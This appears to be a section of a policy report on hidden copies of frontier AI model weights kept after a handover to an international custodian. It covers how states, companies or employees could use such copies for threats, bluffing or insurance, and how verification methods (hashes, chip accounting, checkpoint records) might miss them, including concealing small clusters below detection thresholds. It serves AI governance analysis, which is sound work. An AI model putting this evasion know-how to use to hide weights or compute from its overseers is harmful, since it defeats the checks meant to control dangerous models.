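A state can threaten to use the copy more credibly than a company or an employee can, because it already has targets, trained operators and some protection from retaliation. It could demonstrate the threat by leaving a harmless file on one of the custodian's secure servers, but the custodian would then look for the flaw it had used and fix it. The state also may not know how well the copy would work in an attack. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, warns that a secret weapon may perform badly if its owners never practise with it under realistic conditions. A threat of cyberattack weakens as defenders repair their software and other attackers get equally good models. A threat of biological attack would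 last longer, but the holder couldn't demonstrate it safely, and few people would believe that a government would start an epidemic that could reach its own population. A company or an employee that threatened its own government with either kind of attack would be more likely to be arrested than to gain leverage.

Publishing the weights takes one person and an internet connection, so an employee can threaten it almost as credibly as a state. To prove possession, the employee could send the custodian a small piece of the file, which would be useless by itself but would match the custodian's own weights. The employee could also arrange for the whole file to go online automatically after an arrest, which would make seizure risky for the custodian. But a holder can publish only once, and would then face punishment with nothing left to trade. A company that published would also give its product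 to its competitors. The threat disappears once open-weight models are as capable as the copy, but it remains strong under a halt.

The threat to resume development depends on chips and skilled staff as well as on the copy. A state may have both, a company might have to work abroad or in secret, and a lone employee has almost no chance of resuming development. The holder could demonstrate the threat most convincingly by letting the custodian test a better model than the one handed over. Showing the custodian a data centre would also be convincing, but would give it something to seize or bomb. The threat weakens as better methods reduce the head start that old weights provide, and a state with the right staff could make much the same threat without the old weights.

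A state with a hidden copy can threaten to leave the arrangement without mentioning the copy. Because it has the copy to fall back on, it can bargain harder and accept a greater risk that talks will fail. The custodian would notice only that this member was unusually stubborn. This is an exception to the rule that secrets give no leverage, but it is dangerous because a custodian that doesn't know about the copy may assume the state is bluffing, as Russia did with Japan, and refuse to give way.

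The state could show that it was serious by leaving in stages, for example by turning away inspectors and then restarting a closed data centre. After the United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran similarly exceeded the agreed limits on uranium enrichment step by step, probably to press Washington to return to the deal or sign a new one, according to War on the Rocks. Leaving with an old copy becomes less attractive if the custodian shares newer models with its members. A company can't easily leave its own government's jurisdiction, and an employee can only resign.

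All four threats also require a believable promise not to carry them out if the custodian complies. Fuhrmann's *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* cites the economist Thomas Schelling's point that a threat to shoot works only if the other person believes that stopping will keep him safe. A holder can offer to delete its copy in return for a concession, but can't prove that it has deleted every duplicate. The custodian has less reason to concede if it might face the same demand a year later.

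### When disclosure stops paying

The holder's choice between disclosure and silence changes over time. In an example with invented values, a state holds a copy with an eight-month lead over public models, and the lead shrinks by one month every month.

- If the state stays silent, quiet use of the copy is worth 2 points for each month of lead that remains.
- If it discloses the copy, there is a 60% chance that the custodian makes a concession, worth 10 points for each month of lead that remains.
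- There is a 40% chance that the custodian refuses and punishes the state instead, which costs the state 40 points.

If L months of lead remain, disclosure is worth 0.6 × 10L − 0.4 × 40 = 6L − 16, and silence is worth 2L.

| Months after the handover | Remaining lead in months | Value of disclosure | Value of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| 2 | 6 | 20 | 12 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 2 | −4 | 4 |
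| 8 | 0 | −16 | 0 |

Disclosure is the better choice for the first four months. Once public models have caught up, the state would risk punishment by disclosing and gain nothing. In practice it might have less than four months, because a custodian would probably become less willing to make concessions as the lead shrank, whereas the example keeps the chance of concessions at 60%. Under a halt, the lead would stay at eight months, and disclosure would remain worth 32 points against 16 for silence.

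The result is different for other holders. A company that would lose 90 points if punished would gain only 12 by disclosing on the first day, so it should stay silent. An employee who faces a long prison sentence, counted as a loss of 200 points, would lose 32 by disclosing.

Long's warning about locking in gains also applies here. If the state expects the custodian to take back half of any concession, the value of disclosure on the first day falls from 32 to 8, and the state should stay silent. Danger that doesn't depend on a lead makes disclosure more valuable. If fear of a biological attack adds a constant 30 points to the concession, disclosure is still worth 2 points in the eighth month, when silence is worth nothing.

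### Nuclear latency: concessions or preventive attack

Governments have long tried to gain influence from weapons they could build but haven't built. Political scientists call the ability to build nuclear weapons quickly "nuclear latency" and disagree about whether it brings concessions or provokes attacks.

*Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe, 2018) describes a 1975 US intelligence assessment that found several American allies using nuclear latency to ask for favours. Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea wanted more military help and firmer defence commitments, and Japan wanted Okinawa back. Volpe argues that a state bargains best when it first becomes able to make the material for a bomb, because its threat is then believable and it can still convincingly promise to stop. That promise becomes harder to believe with each further step towards a bomb.

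Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, disagrees about the further steps. He thinks being technically closer to a bomb helps a state as long as other countries don't believe it has decided to build one. In his 20 case studies and statistical comparisons, states that could make bomb material but showed restraint had fewer crises, and their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. States with the same technology and a determined weapons programme got less reliable protection and risked preventive attack. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps also counted 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a country seriously considered attacking another's nuclear plants to stop it from getting a bomb.

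Other researchers are more sceptical. Mehta and Whitlark studied statistically when latency helps or burdens states, and concluded that latency alone brings few security benefits. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz thought it would simply make the world less stable.

*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (Brewer, 2026) finds that Iran's ability to build a bomb quickly failed to deter major attacks by Israel and later the United States. From 2023 to 2025, Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, according to *Israel and the US strike Iran* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026).

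The attacks count against some Iranian officials' belief that latency alone would protect the country, but they don't settle the dispute between Volpe and Fuhrmann. Two months before the June 2025 strikes, Fuhrmann wrote that Iran had the right technology but that some American and Israeli officials thought it was determined to build a bomb. Volpe could equally say that Iran had come too close to make a believable promise. Iran also had other conflicts with Israel, so Brewer's correlation can't show how much of the danger came from its nuclear programme.

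Volpe and Fuhrmann agree that a latent state needs to convince others of its restraint, which would be very hard for the holder of a withheld copy. Japan's leverage rests on publicly known facilities that international inspectors visit. The holder of a secret copy would reveal its broken promise along with its capability, and couldn't offer inspectors a single plant to watch. The nuclear record therefore suggests that disclosure is more likely to provoke countermeasures than to win lasting concessions. It is weaker evidence about whether the custodian would attack, because there may be no useful target to bomb.

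### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a way for states to deter one another from seeking an overwhelming lead in AI. Its central prediction is that states will disable a rival's project before it succeeds rather than accept such a lead. They might start with covert sabotage or cyberattacks, and use missiles on data centres as a last resort. If every state expects this, none has much reason to start. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

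Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think this arrangement is stable only if states can see and sabotage one another's projects. Both are probably possible with today's frontier training, which needs many thousands of chips, but neither is possible with a file on a disconnected drive. Sabotage could therefore deter a state from resuming large-scale development, but it wouldn't stop it from keeping the copy, publishing it or using it on a few hidden servers.

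*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the related objection that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. A holder who resumed development on an isolated network would bring that situation closer.

Fearon shows that no peaceful settlement will hold if the advantage of attacking first is greater than the two sides' combined costs of fighting. In his $100 example, those costs are $40, or 40% of what is at stake. Suppose a custodian has an 80% chance of prevailing if it hits a secret data centre before a new model is finished, but only 20% if it waits. That 60-point advantage exceeds the 40% cost of fighting, so the custodian can't be trusted to wait, whatever it has promised. A copy without a data centre is different because the holder can scatter duplicates in advance.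 The custodian has little reason to hurry if attacking early raises its chance only from 20% to 30%.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to states racing towards superintelligence and concludes that the difficulty of making believable promises adds significantly to the risk of pre-emptive war. A hidden copy would make those promises harder to believe. A custodian that suspected a state of secretly resuming development might also sabotage a harmless data centre because it couldn't see what the computers there were doing.

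### Bluffing

A former holder that kept no copy can't prove it, so it may be tempted to leave others unsure. Fuhrmann's *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* calls this strategy "deterrence by doubt", a term from the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström. Before the ground war of 1991, the American commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Iraq might have a nuclear bomb. Iraq had none, and the doubt didn't stop the coalition from attacking. In the early 1990s the CIA put the chance that North Korea had one or two nuclear weapons at about 50%. Fuhrmann thinks this uncertainty may have influenced some American officials when they considered an attack in 1994, so doubt may sometimes deter.

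A bluff about a withheld copy works better as a hint than as an outright claim, because the custodian can test a claim by asking a new question and demanding the model's output probabilities. A bluffer could try to get these from the custodian's own public service, but the custodian could base the test on a version of the model that it doesn't offer to customers. Refusing the test wouldn't show whether the former holder has a copy, because a real holder might also refuse for fear of giving away its location.

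Hinting at a hidden copy loses its value if former holders without one hint just as often as those who have one. Suppose one former holder in five has kept a copy, and half of those with a copy hint at it, compared with a tenth of those without. Out of every 100 former holders, ten with a copy and eight bluffers would hint, so a hint would raise the chance of a real copy from 20% to about 56%. If bluffing worked, more of those without a copy would try it. Once half of them did, a hint would leave the chance at 20%.

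The custodian may also respond to a bluff as it would to a real copy. Saddam Hussein's ambiguity about weapons he no longer had may have worried Iran, but it didn't prevent the invasion of 2003. A bluffer that later wants to cooperate has no copy to hand over. An honest laboratory with poor records would be in the same position, so a custodian that punishes on suspicion alone gives others less reason to be honest.

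### A copy kept as insurance

Some holders might keep a copy without intending to threaten anybody. A custodian with the only frontier models could use them against its own members, fall under the control of one government, or collapse and lose the models. A former holder without a copy would then depend on whoever took over. The Strategist's *US’s Iran strike may have strengthened Tehran’s nuclear resolve* suggests that Iran's leaders could conclude from Ukraine, Libya and Iraq that states which give up their nuclear weapons don't last. The comparison is loose, since Iraq never had a bomb and Ukraine never had full control of the Soviet weapons on its territory. Still, a government deciding whether to hand over its models would probably think of the same cases.

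In 1984, the writer Jonathan Schell proposed that states dismantle their nuclear warheads but openly keep the ability to rebuild them, so that an aggressor would expect its victims to rearm. Waltz objected that states would then race to rearm first in a crisis.

Keeping a secret copy as insurance has further disadvantages. It can't discourage a custodian from abusing its power, because the custodian doesn't know about it. Every other member has the same reason to keep a copy, and if they all did, the handover would achieve very little. Thieves could steal the copy. The holder alone would decide when the custodian had failed, and a later government might decide differently from the one that hid the copy. Other members couldn't tell whether a copy was kept for protection or attack, because the files would be identical. The copy also becomes less useful as insurance as the model becomes outdated.

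The handover agreement could provide most of the same protection openly. For example, five countries could each keep an encrypted copy and one part of the key, and any three parts would unlock it. If the custodian collapsed, three of the countries could recover the model together, but none could use it alone. This would fail if the custodian seized the copies before turning on its members, or if three of the countries conspired. A state that feared seizure would therefore still have some reason to hide a copy, especially if the custodian was very powerful and answered to no one. A laboratory has a weaker case if courts and elections can still restrain the state that takes its models. A lone employee has the weakest case, because one person would be secretly deciding for everyone else.

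## Verification studies: how complete a check must be

At a handover, the old holder would give the custodian a list of its models and every place it stores their weights. The list is correct if everything on it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Suppose a laboratory lists 40 storage sites, and inspectors visit all 40 and find exactly the files it described. The list is correct, but if there is a forty-first site it is incomplete, and careful inspection of the other 40 may never reveal that. Inspectors in Syria could likewise confirm what the government had declared long before they could find what it had left out.

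In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe verification as checking that declarations are "correct and complete". For a handover, a complete list must include every model the previous holder trained, whether or not it was released. It must also include every copy of each model, because a laboratory could name all its models honestly and still keep an undeclared copy of the best one.

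### Proving that a file exists, and that it doesn't

The old holder can easily prove that it has a file. The custodian can compare output probabilities from the old holder's copy with those from its own model. It can also pick a few thousand random positions in the file, add a fresh random number, and ask the old holder for a hash, a short code calculated from the data at those positions and the random number. Any change to the inputs changes the code, so the old holder can answer correctly only if it can read those parts of the file. A few more rounds with new positions would remove any doubt.

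No such test can prove absence, because an old holder that kept a copy can fail on purpose and look just like one that deleted everything. *Proving Erasure* (2019) explains that copying ordinary digital information is undetectable, so a server can't prove that it didn't secretly keep a backup. The paper explores a quantum solution, since an unknown quantum state can't be copied perfectly. But the owner would have to put the data into quantum form before giving it to anyone, and a laboratory's weights have been ordinary files from the start.

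*Proof of Unlearning* (2022) addresses a narrower problem, how a company can prove that it has removed one person's data from a trained model. It assumes that the company won't keep a copy of the old model, because storage costs money. That assumption fails for a frontier model, whose weights may fit on a drive costing a few hundred dollars.

Inspectors can sometimes prove that a file is absent from one machine. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on checking AI agreements, describes a test in which a server fills its memory with random data and the verifier asks for samples of it back. A group of servers with 100 chips of 192 gigabytes each has 19.2 terabytes of memory. If the random data fills 99.99% of that, the remaining space is less than 2 gigabytes, which is too small for a terabyte-sized model, although a copy could still be on a drive elsewhere.

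Verifiers can also prove that certain chips didn't run a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews a design that would account for all the work a set of chips has done. If the declared work fills all the chips' time, they had none left to run a hidden model. This proof applies only to the chips that the system covers. A check on use might be enough to prevent misuse if it covered every chip suitable for running the model.

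### Keeping the weights in a few places from the start

Scher and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, have looked most directly at unlisted copies. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they write that a verifier monitoring a model's use must know of every running copy and ensure that the agreed oversight applies to each one. The verifier fails to meet the first condition if even one copy in use is unlisted.

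They would meet that condition by preventing copies rather than searching for them. They prefer to keep the weights under close monitoring in the data centre where the developer trained the model, or in a few such places. This can work because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. If a data centre's outgoing link carried only 100 kilobytes per second, plenty for text from a small group of servers, sending out a 1.17-terabyte file would take 135 days. Guards would also have to stop anyone from carrying out the weights on a drive.

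This security also has to hold against the people who run the site, and possibly against their government, which is harder. Scher and Thiergart suggest that countries work together on it, and estimate the method would take one to five years to develop. They warn that strong security around the weights "may be the only chance" to monitor how people use a model.

For a model that already exists, this advice mostly comes too late, because confining the weights now does nothing about copies made earlier. It would work much better for models that developers haven't trained yet. If a model's weights had never left three guarded sites, the new custodian would have to do little more than replace the guards.

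Scher and Thiergart also consider encrypting the weights so that only certain chips can read them, and keeping one small but essential part of the model in a monitored centre. Neither would rule out a copy made earlier by a previous holder that had the whole model in readable form. That holder might also be able to train a replacement for a missing part.

Another approach is to control the chips that could run a copy. Scher and Thiergart think this may be feasible but very difficult if the model needs more than about 64 leading chips. They think it is probably infeasible if the model runs on consumer hardware, although restricting data-centre chips could still help if the model runs much more slowly on that hardware. Large models released in 2026 already run on a single server, so chip controls can't be relied on to keep a hidden copy of one from running.

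### Watching the chips

Baker and colleagues build their system around chips because AI chips are specialised and take up a lot of room, while data and algorithms take up very little. A verifier would check four things:

- The declared work happened as described.
- The declared work followed the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- Nobody has a large undeclared data centre or scattered collection of chips.

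Inspectors can check these using chip inventories, attestation (a chip's signed report of what it has run) and staff interviews. The system is only as good as the weakest of the four checks, because a cheater will choose the violation inspectors are least likely to catch.

A withheld copy falls outside this system unless its holder uses it on a large scale, which Baker and colleagues define as using thousands of high-end chips for several months. They chose this scope partly to avoid intruding on smaller computers, and they admit that a frontier model may not need large-scale use to be dangerous. A small installation could go undetected because its readings fall within the margin of error of power meters and similar sensors. It would also need few people, which makes a whistleblower less likely. Security features in the chips, or devices that intercept traffic between chips, might reveal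 smaller uses, but only on chips equipped with them.

According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, intelligence agencies' past estimates of covert assets such as tanks and warheads had a median error of 15%. Chips may be easier to count, but according to the essay it would still be hard to rule out that a state has diverted 5% of its computing power. In a hypothetical country with a million AI chips, that would be 50,000 chips. An inventory could therefore be unusually accurate by historical standards and still miss a server used for hacking, or even a cluster large enough for serious AI research.

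Large sites aren't always easy to find either. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips, with each cluster drawing about as much power as 5,500 American homes. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats sites with the equivalent of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips as detectable. That figure comes from a single analysis, which doesn't show how small a site inspectors could find, and the paper says active concealment needs more study.

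Much of the newer technical work concerns machines that the verifier already knows about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers evidence of what a declared cluster has done, and places undeclared computing resources "fully outside" its scope. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares the current a chip draws with a reference for its declared work. The method flagged every type of evasion in the test, but an alarm shows only that the chip's activity didn't match what was declared. The test used only one chip and a small model with 168 million weights.

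*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, finds that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort, even if developers can train large models across many small sites. The report considers agreements to share knowledge, share resources, pool resources, prepare for emergencies and regulate AI. A handover resembles sharing knowledge but adds a promise to keep nothing, which isn't one of these five types. Harack and colleagues also consider chips easier to control than data or algorithms, so their fairly optimistic finding about data centres doesn't apply to a stored file.

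Spying might catch some of what these systems miss. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from MIRI, would have the United States and China each run their own verification effort alongside the joint one. It notes that states' intelligence helped the IAEA with Iran's undeclared enrichment and led the agency to demand a special inspection over North Korea's undeclared plutonium. Both cases involved industrial plants, whereas spies would probably find a hidden file only through an informant or an intercepted message. Scher and Thiergart expect intelligence services to notice some powerful secret models from their economic or military effects, but warn that AI development and cyber operations may be hard to detect. Those are two of the most likely uses for a withheld copy.

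### A record of every checkpoint

Two 2026 proposals would make a laboratory's list of models easier to trust. One of them, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, is a working draft for MIRI by Cankaya. It deals with checkpoints, the versions of a model that developers regularly save during training, and suggests an agreement under which developers commit to every checkpoint as they go. The developer calculates a hash of each checkpoint and gives it to an independent body. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, but if the developer later presents different weights as that checkpoint, the hashes won't match. With a full record, a laboratory couldn't easily hand over its second-best model and pretend it was the best.

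An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single weight, so the holder of a stolen or hidden checkpoint could easily disguise it. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a fingerprint that would let a later verifier link a checkpoint to the recorded training run by comparing the numbers geometrically, which should still work after small changes to the weights. If a copy turned up years later, the custodian could identify which model it came from.

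Neither proposal counts copies. All copies of a recorded checkpoint have the same hash, so the record would look the same with one copy or fifty. The table shows what each kind of design would miss.

| Design | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping weights at a few guarded sites (Scher and Thiergart) | Attempts to remove weights after the rules take effect | Any harm from a copy made earlier |
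| Accounting for large-scale computing (Baker and colleagues) | New frontier training runs; mass use of a model | Hacking or biological help from a few servers; publication of the weights; threats of either |
| Checking declared clusters by their data traffic or electric current | Use of the copy on declared machines | Any harm from use on other machines; publication |
| Recording every checkpoint (Cankaya) | A better model that the laboratory left off its list | Any harm from a spare copy of a listed model |
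| Intelligence work and protection for staff who talk | Possibly any of these harms | A copy that two or three loyal people hide and rarely use |

### What a later discovery is worth

If the check at the handover misses a copy, the custodian may still find it later. How much that helps depends on how quickly the danger fades. The following calculation uses invented values to illustrate this.

Suppose the danger from a copy halves every h months, and the custodian discovers hidden copies at a steady monthly rate r. At r = 0.1, it has about a 10% chance of finding the copy in any given month and a 70% chance within a year. After t months, the remaining danger is 2^(−t/h) of what it was on the first day, and the chance that the copy is still hidden is e^(−rt). Multiplying the two and adding up over all future months gives:

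expected total danger = 1 / (r + ln 2 / h)

The unit is one month of danger at the first day's level.

| Danger halves every | No discovery (r = 0) | Slow discovery (r = 0.02) | Faster discovery (r = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8.7 | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| 2 years | 35 | 20 | 7.8 |
| 10 years | 173 | 39 | 9.5 |
| Never | unbounded | 50 | 10 |

If the danger halves every six months, raising r from 0 to 0.1 cuts the total by 46%, since fading already limits the total considerably without discovery. If the danger never fades, the total grows without limit at r = 0 but is 10 at r = 0.1. If the danger stays constant during a five-year halt and then halves every six months, raising r from 0 to 0.1 cuts the total from about 69 to 10, a reduction of about 85%.

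Unlike ongoing searching, a thorough check on the day of the handover lowers every entry in the table by the same proportion. If it finds half of all hidden copies, it halves the expected danger. For danger with a six-month half-life, that is a slightly larger reduction than years of searching at r = 0.1 would achieve. A custodian facing danger that fades should therefore put most of its effort into the first weeks. If the danger lasts, the custodian also has to keep searching, because the expected total remains unbounded even after it is halved.

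A monthly discovery rate of 0.1 may be far too optimistic. If the average search took 12 years, roughly as long as it took to find the undeclared bombs and rockets in Syria, the rate would be about 0.007, and the total for a six-month half-life would fall by less than 6%. If duplicates meant that only half of all discoveries led the custodian to the last remaining copy, a rate of 0.1 would have the same effect as a rate of 0.05, and the cut would shrink from 46% to 30%.

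The formula also assumes that harm accumulates month by month, which suits a long hacking campaign better than a single disaster. Suppose instead that a holder has a constant 0.1% chance each month of causing an epidemic with the copy's help. The chance that the epidemic comes before discovery is 0.001 / (0.001 + r), or about 1% at r = 0.1 and about 5% at r = 0.02. Without discovery, the chance of an epidemic is about 11% over ten years and keeps rising.

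### How much a custodian can afford to miss

Arms control has usually tolerated some risk of undetected cheating. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States asked for seven. Each government based its number on a political judgement about how much uncertainty it could accept, not on seismology. Daley expects the same with AI. He writes that "we will not prove the negative" and argues that verification should detect cheating with serious consequences in time to respond.

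He also explains why a custodian shouldn't simply demand more access. Every inspection reveals secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement, so the inspected state resists. Its resistance leaves more uncertainty, which leads to further demands. Searching for a file would be an extreme case, because the file could be on any drive the government owns, including those of its intelligence services.

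Cankaya similarly wants evasion to be either very likely to fail or too small to matter, though he leaves open how much would matter. He relies partly on deterrence, which works when the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain from cheating. If a cheater would gain 10 points by cheating and lose 40 by getting caught, a detection chance above 25% is enough.

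Random checks can easily reach that level against someone who cheats repeatedly. If inspectors examine 1% of all computing jobs, a cheater who runs 500 forbidden jobs has less than a 1% chance of escaping detection (0.99^500). But keeping a copy of the weights takes only one forbidden act, and storing that copy on a drive involves no further computing jobs that a random check could catch.

The opposing view is that one missed copy can defeat the purpose of the handover, because the copies are identical and finding most of them removes little of the danger. Scher and Thiergart write that governance becomes much harder once the danger comes from running existing models, since doing harm no longer requires an expensive new training run. Even Daley, who accepts some uncertainty, says that detecting a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model gives inspectors information but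 no warning.

Both views are right about some harms. For hacking, as long as other developers keep advancing, the custodian mainly needs to find copies of models that are better than anything the public can download. It has to find them within the first few months, because past frontier models stayed ahead of open-weight models for five to nine months. After that, missing a copy is tolerable. Hospitals with equipment that nobody updates would still be at risk, but the public models would also put them at risk.

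During a halt, the search must continue for as long as the halt lasts. The custodian should concentrate on finding models that can build working exploits. Missing a model that can only find flaws is less dangerous, unless the holder has the means to train it further.

Finding the chips matters more for preventing renewed development than finding the weights. Training a new model could take weeks or months, and inspectors would need to find a cluster of thousands of chips before the training finished. They could miss a drive holding the weights for years without much harm from renewed development, provided they would notice its holder assembling such a cluster. RAND's approach suits this task well, but it could miss a few hundred chips being used to improve an old model through post-training.

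A copy kept for bargaining is hard to find while its holder stays silent, but it gives the holder little leverage until they reveal it. The custodian can tolerate missing the copy if it could cope with the holder publishing the weights. Otherwise, the custodian has to find the copy before the holder makes a threat, because a raid afterwards might trigger publication.

Models that could help someone make biological weapons require the most complete check. If a model could give its likely holder serious help with a weapon that might cause a catastrophe, the custodian would have to find every copy before anyone used one, and none of the designs above can guarantee that. The custodian can tolerate missing copies of models well below that level of capability, as long as further training couldn't bring them up to it. For the most dangerous models, governments would have to require strict confinement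 before training begins, or require developers to leave the dangerous knowledge out. For models that already exist, governments should prepare vaccines, disease surveillance and DNA screening on the assumption that somebody has kept a copy.
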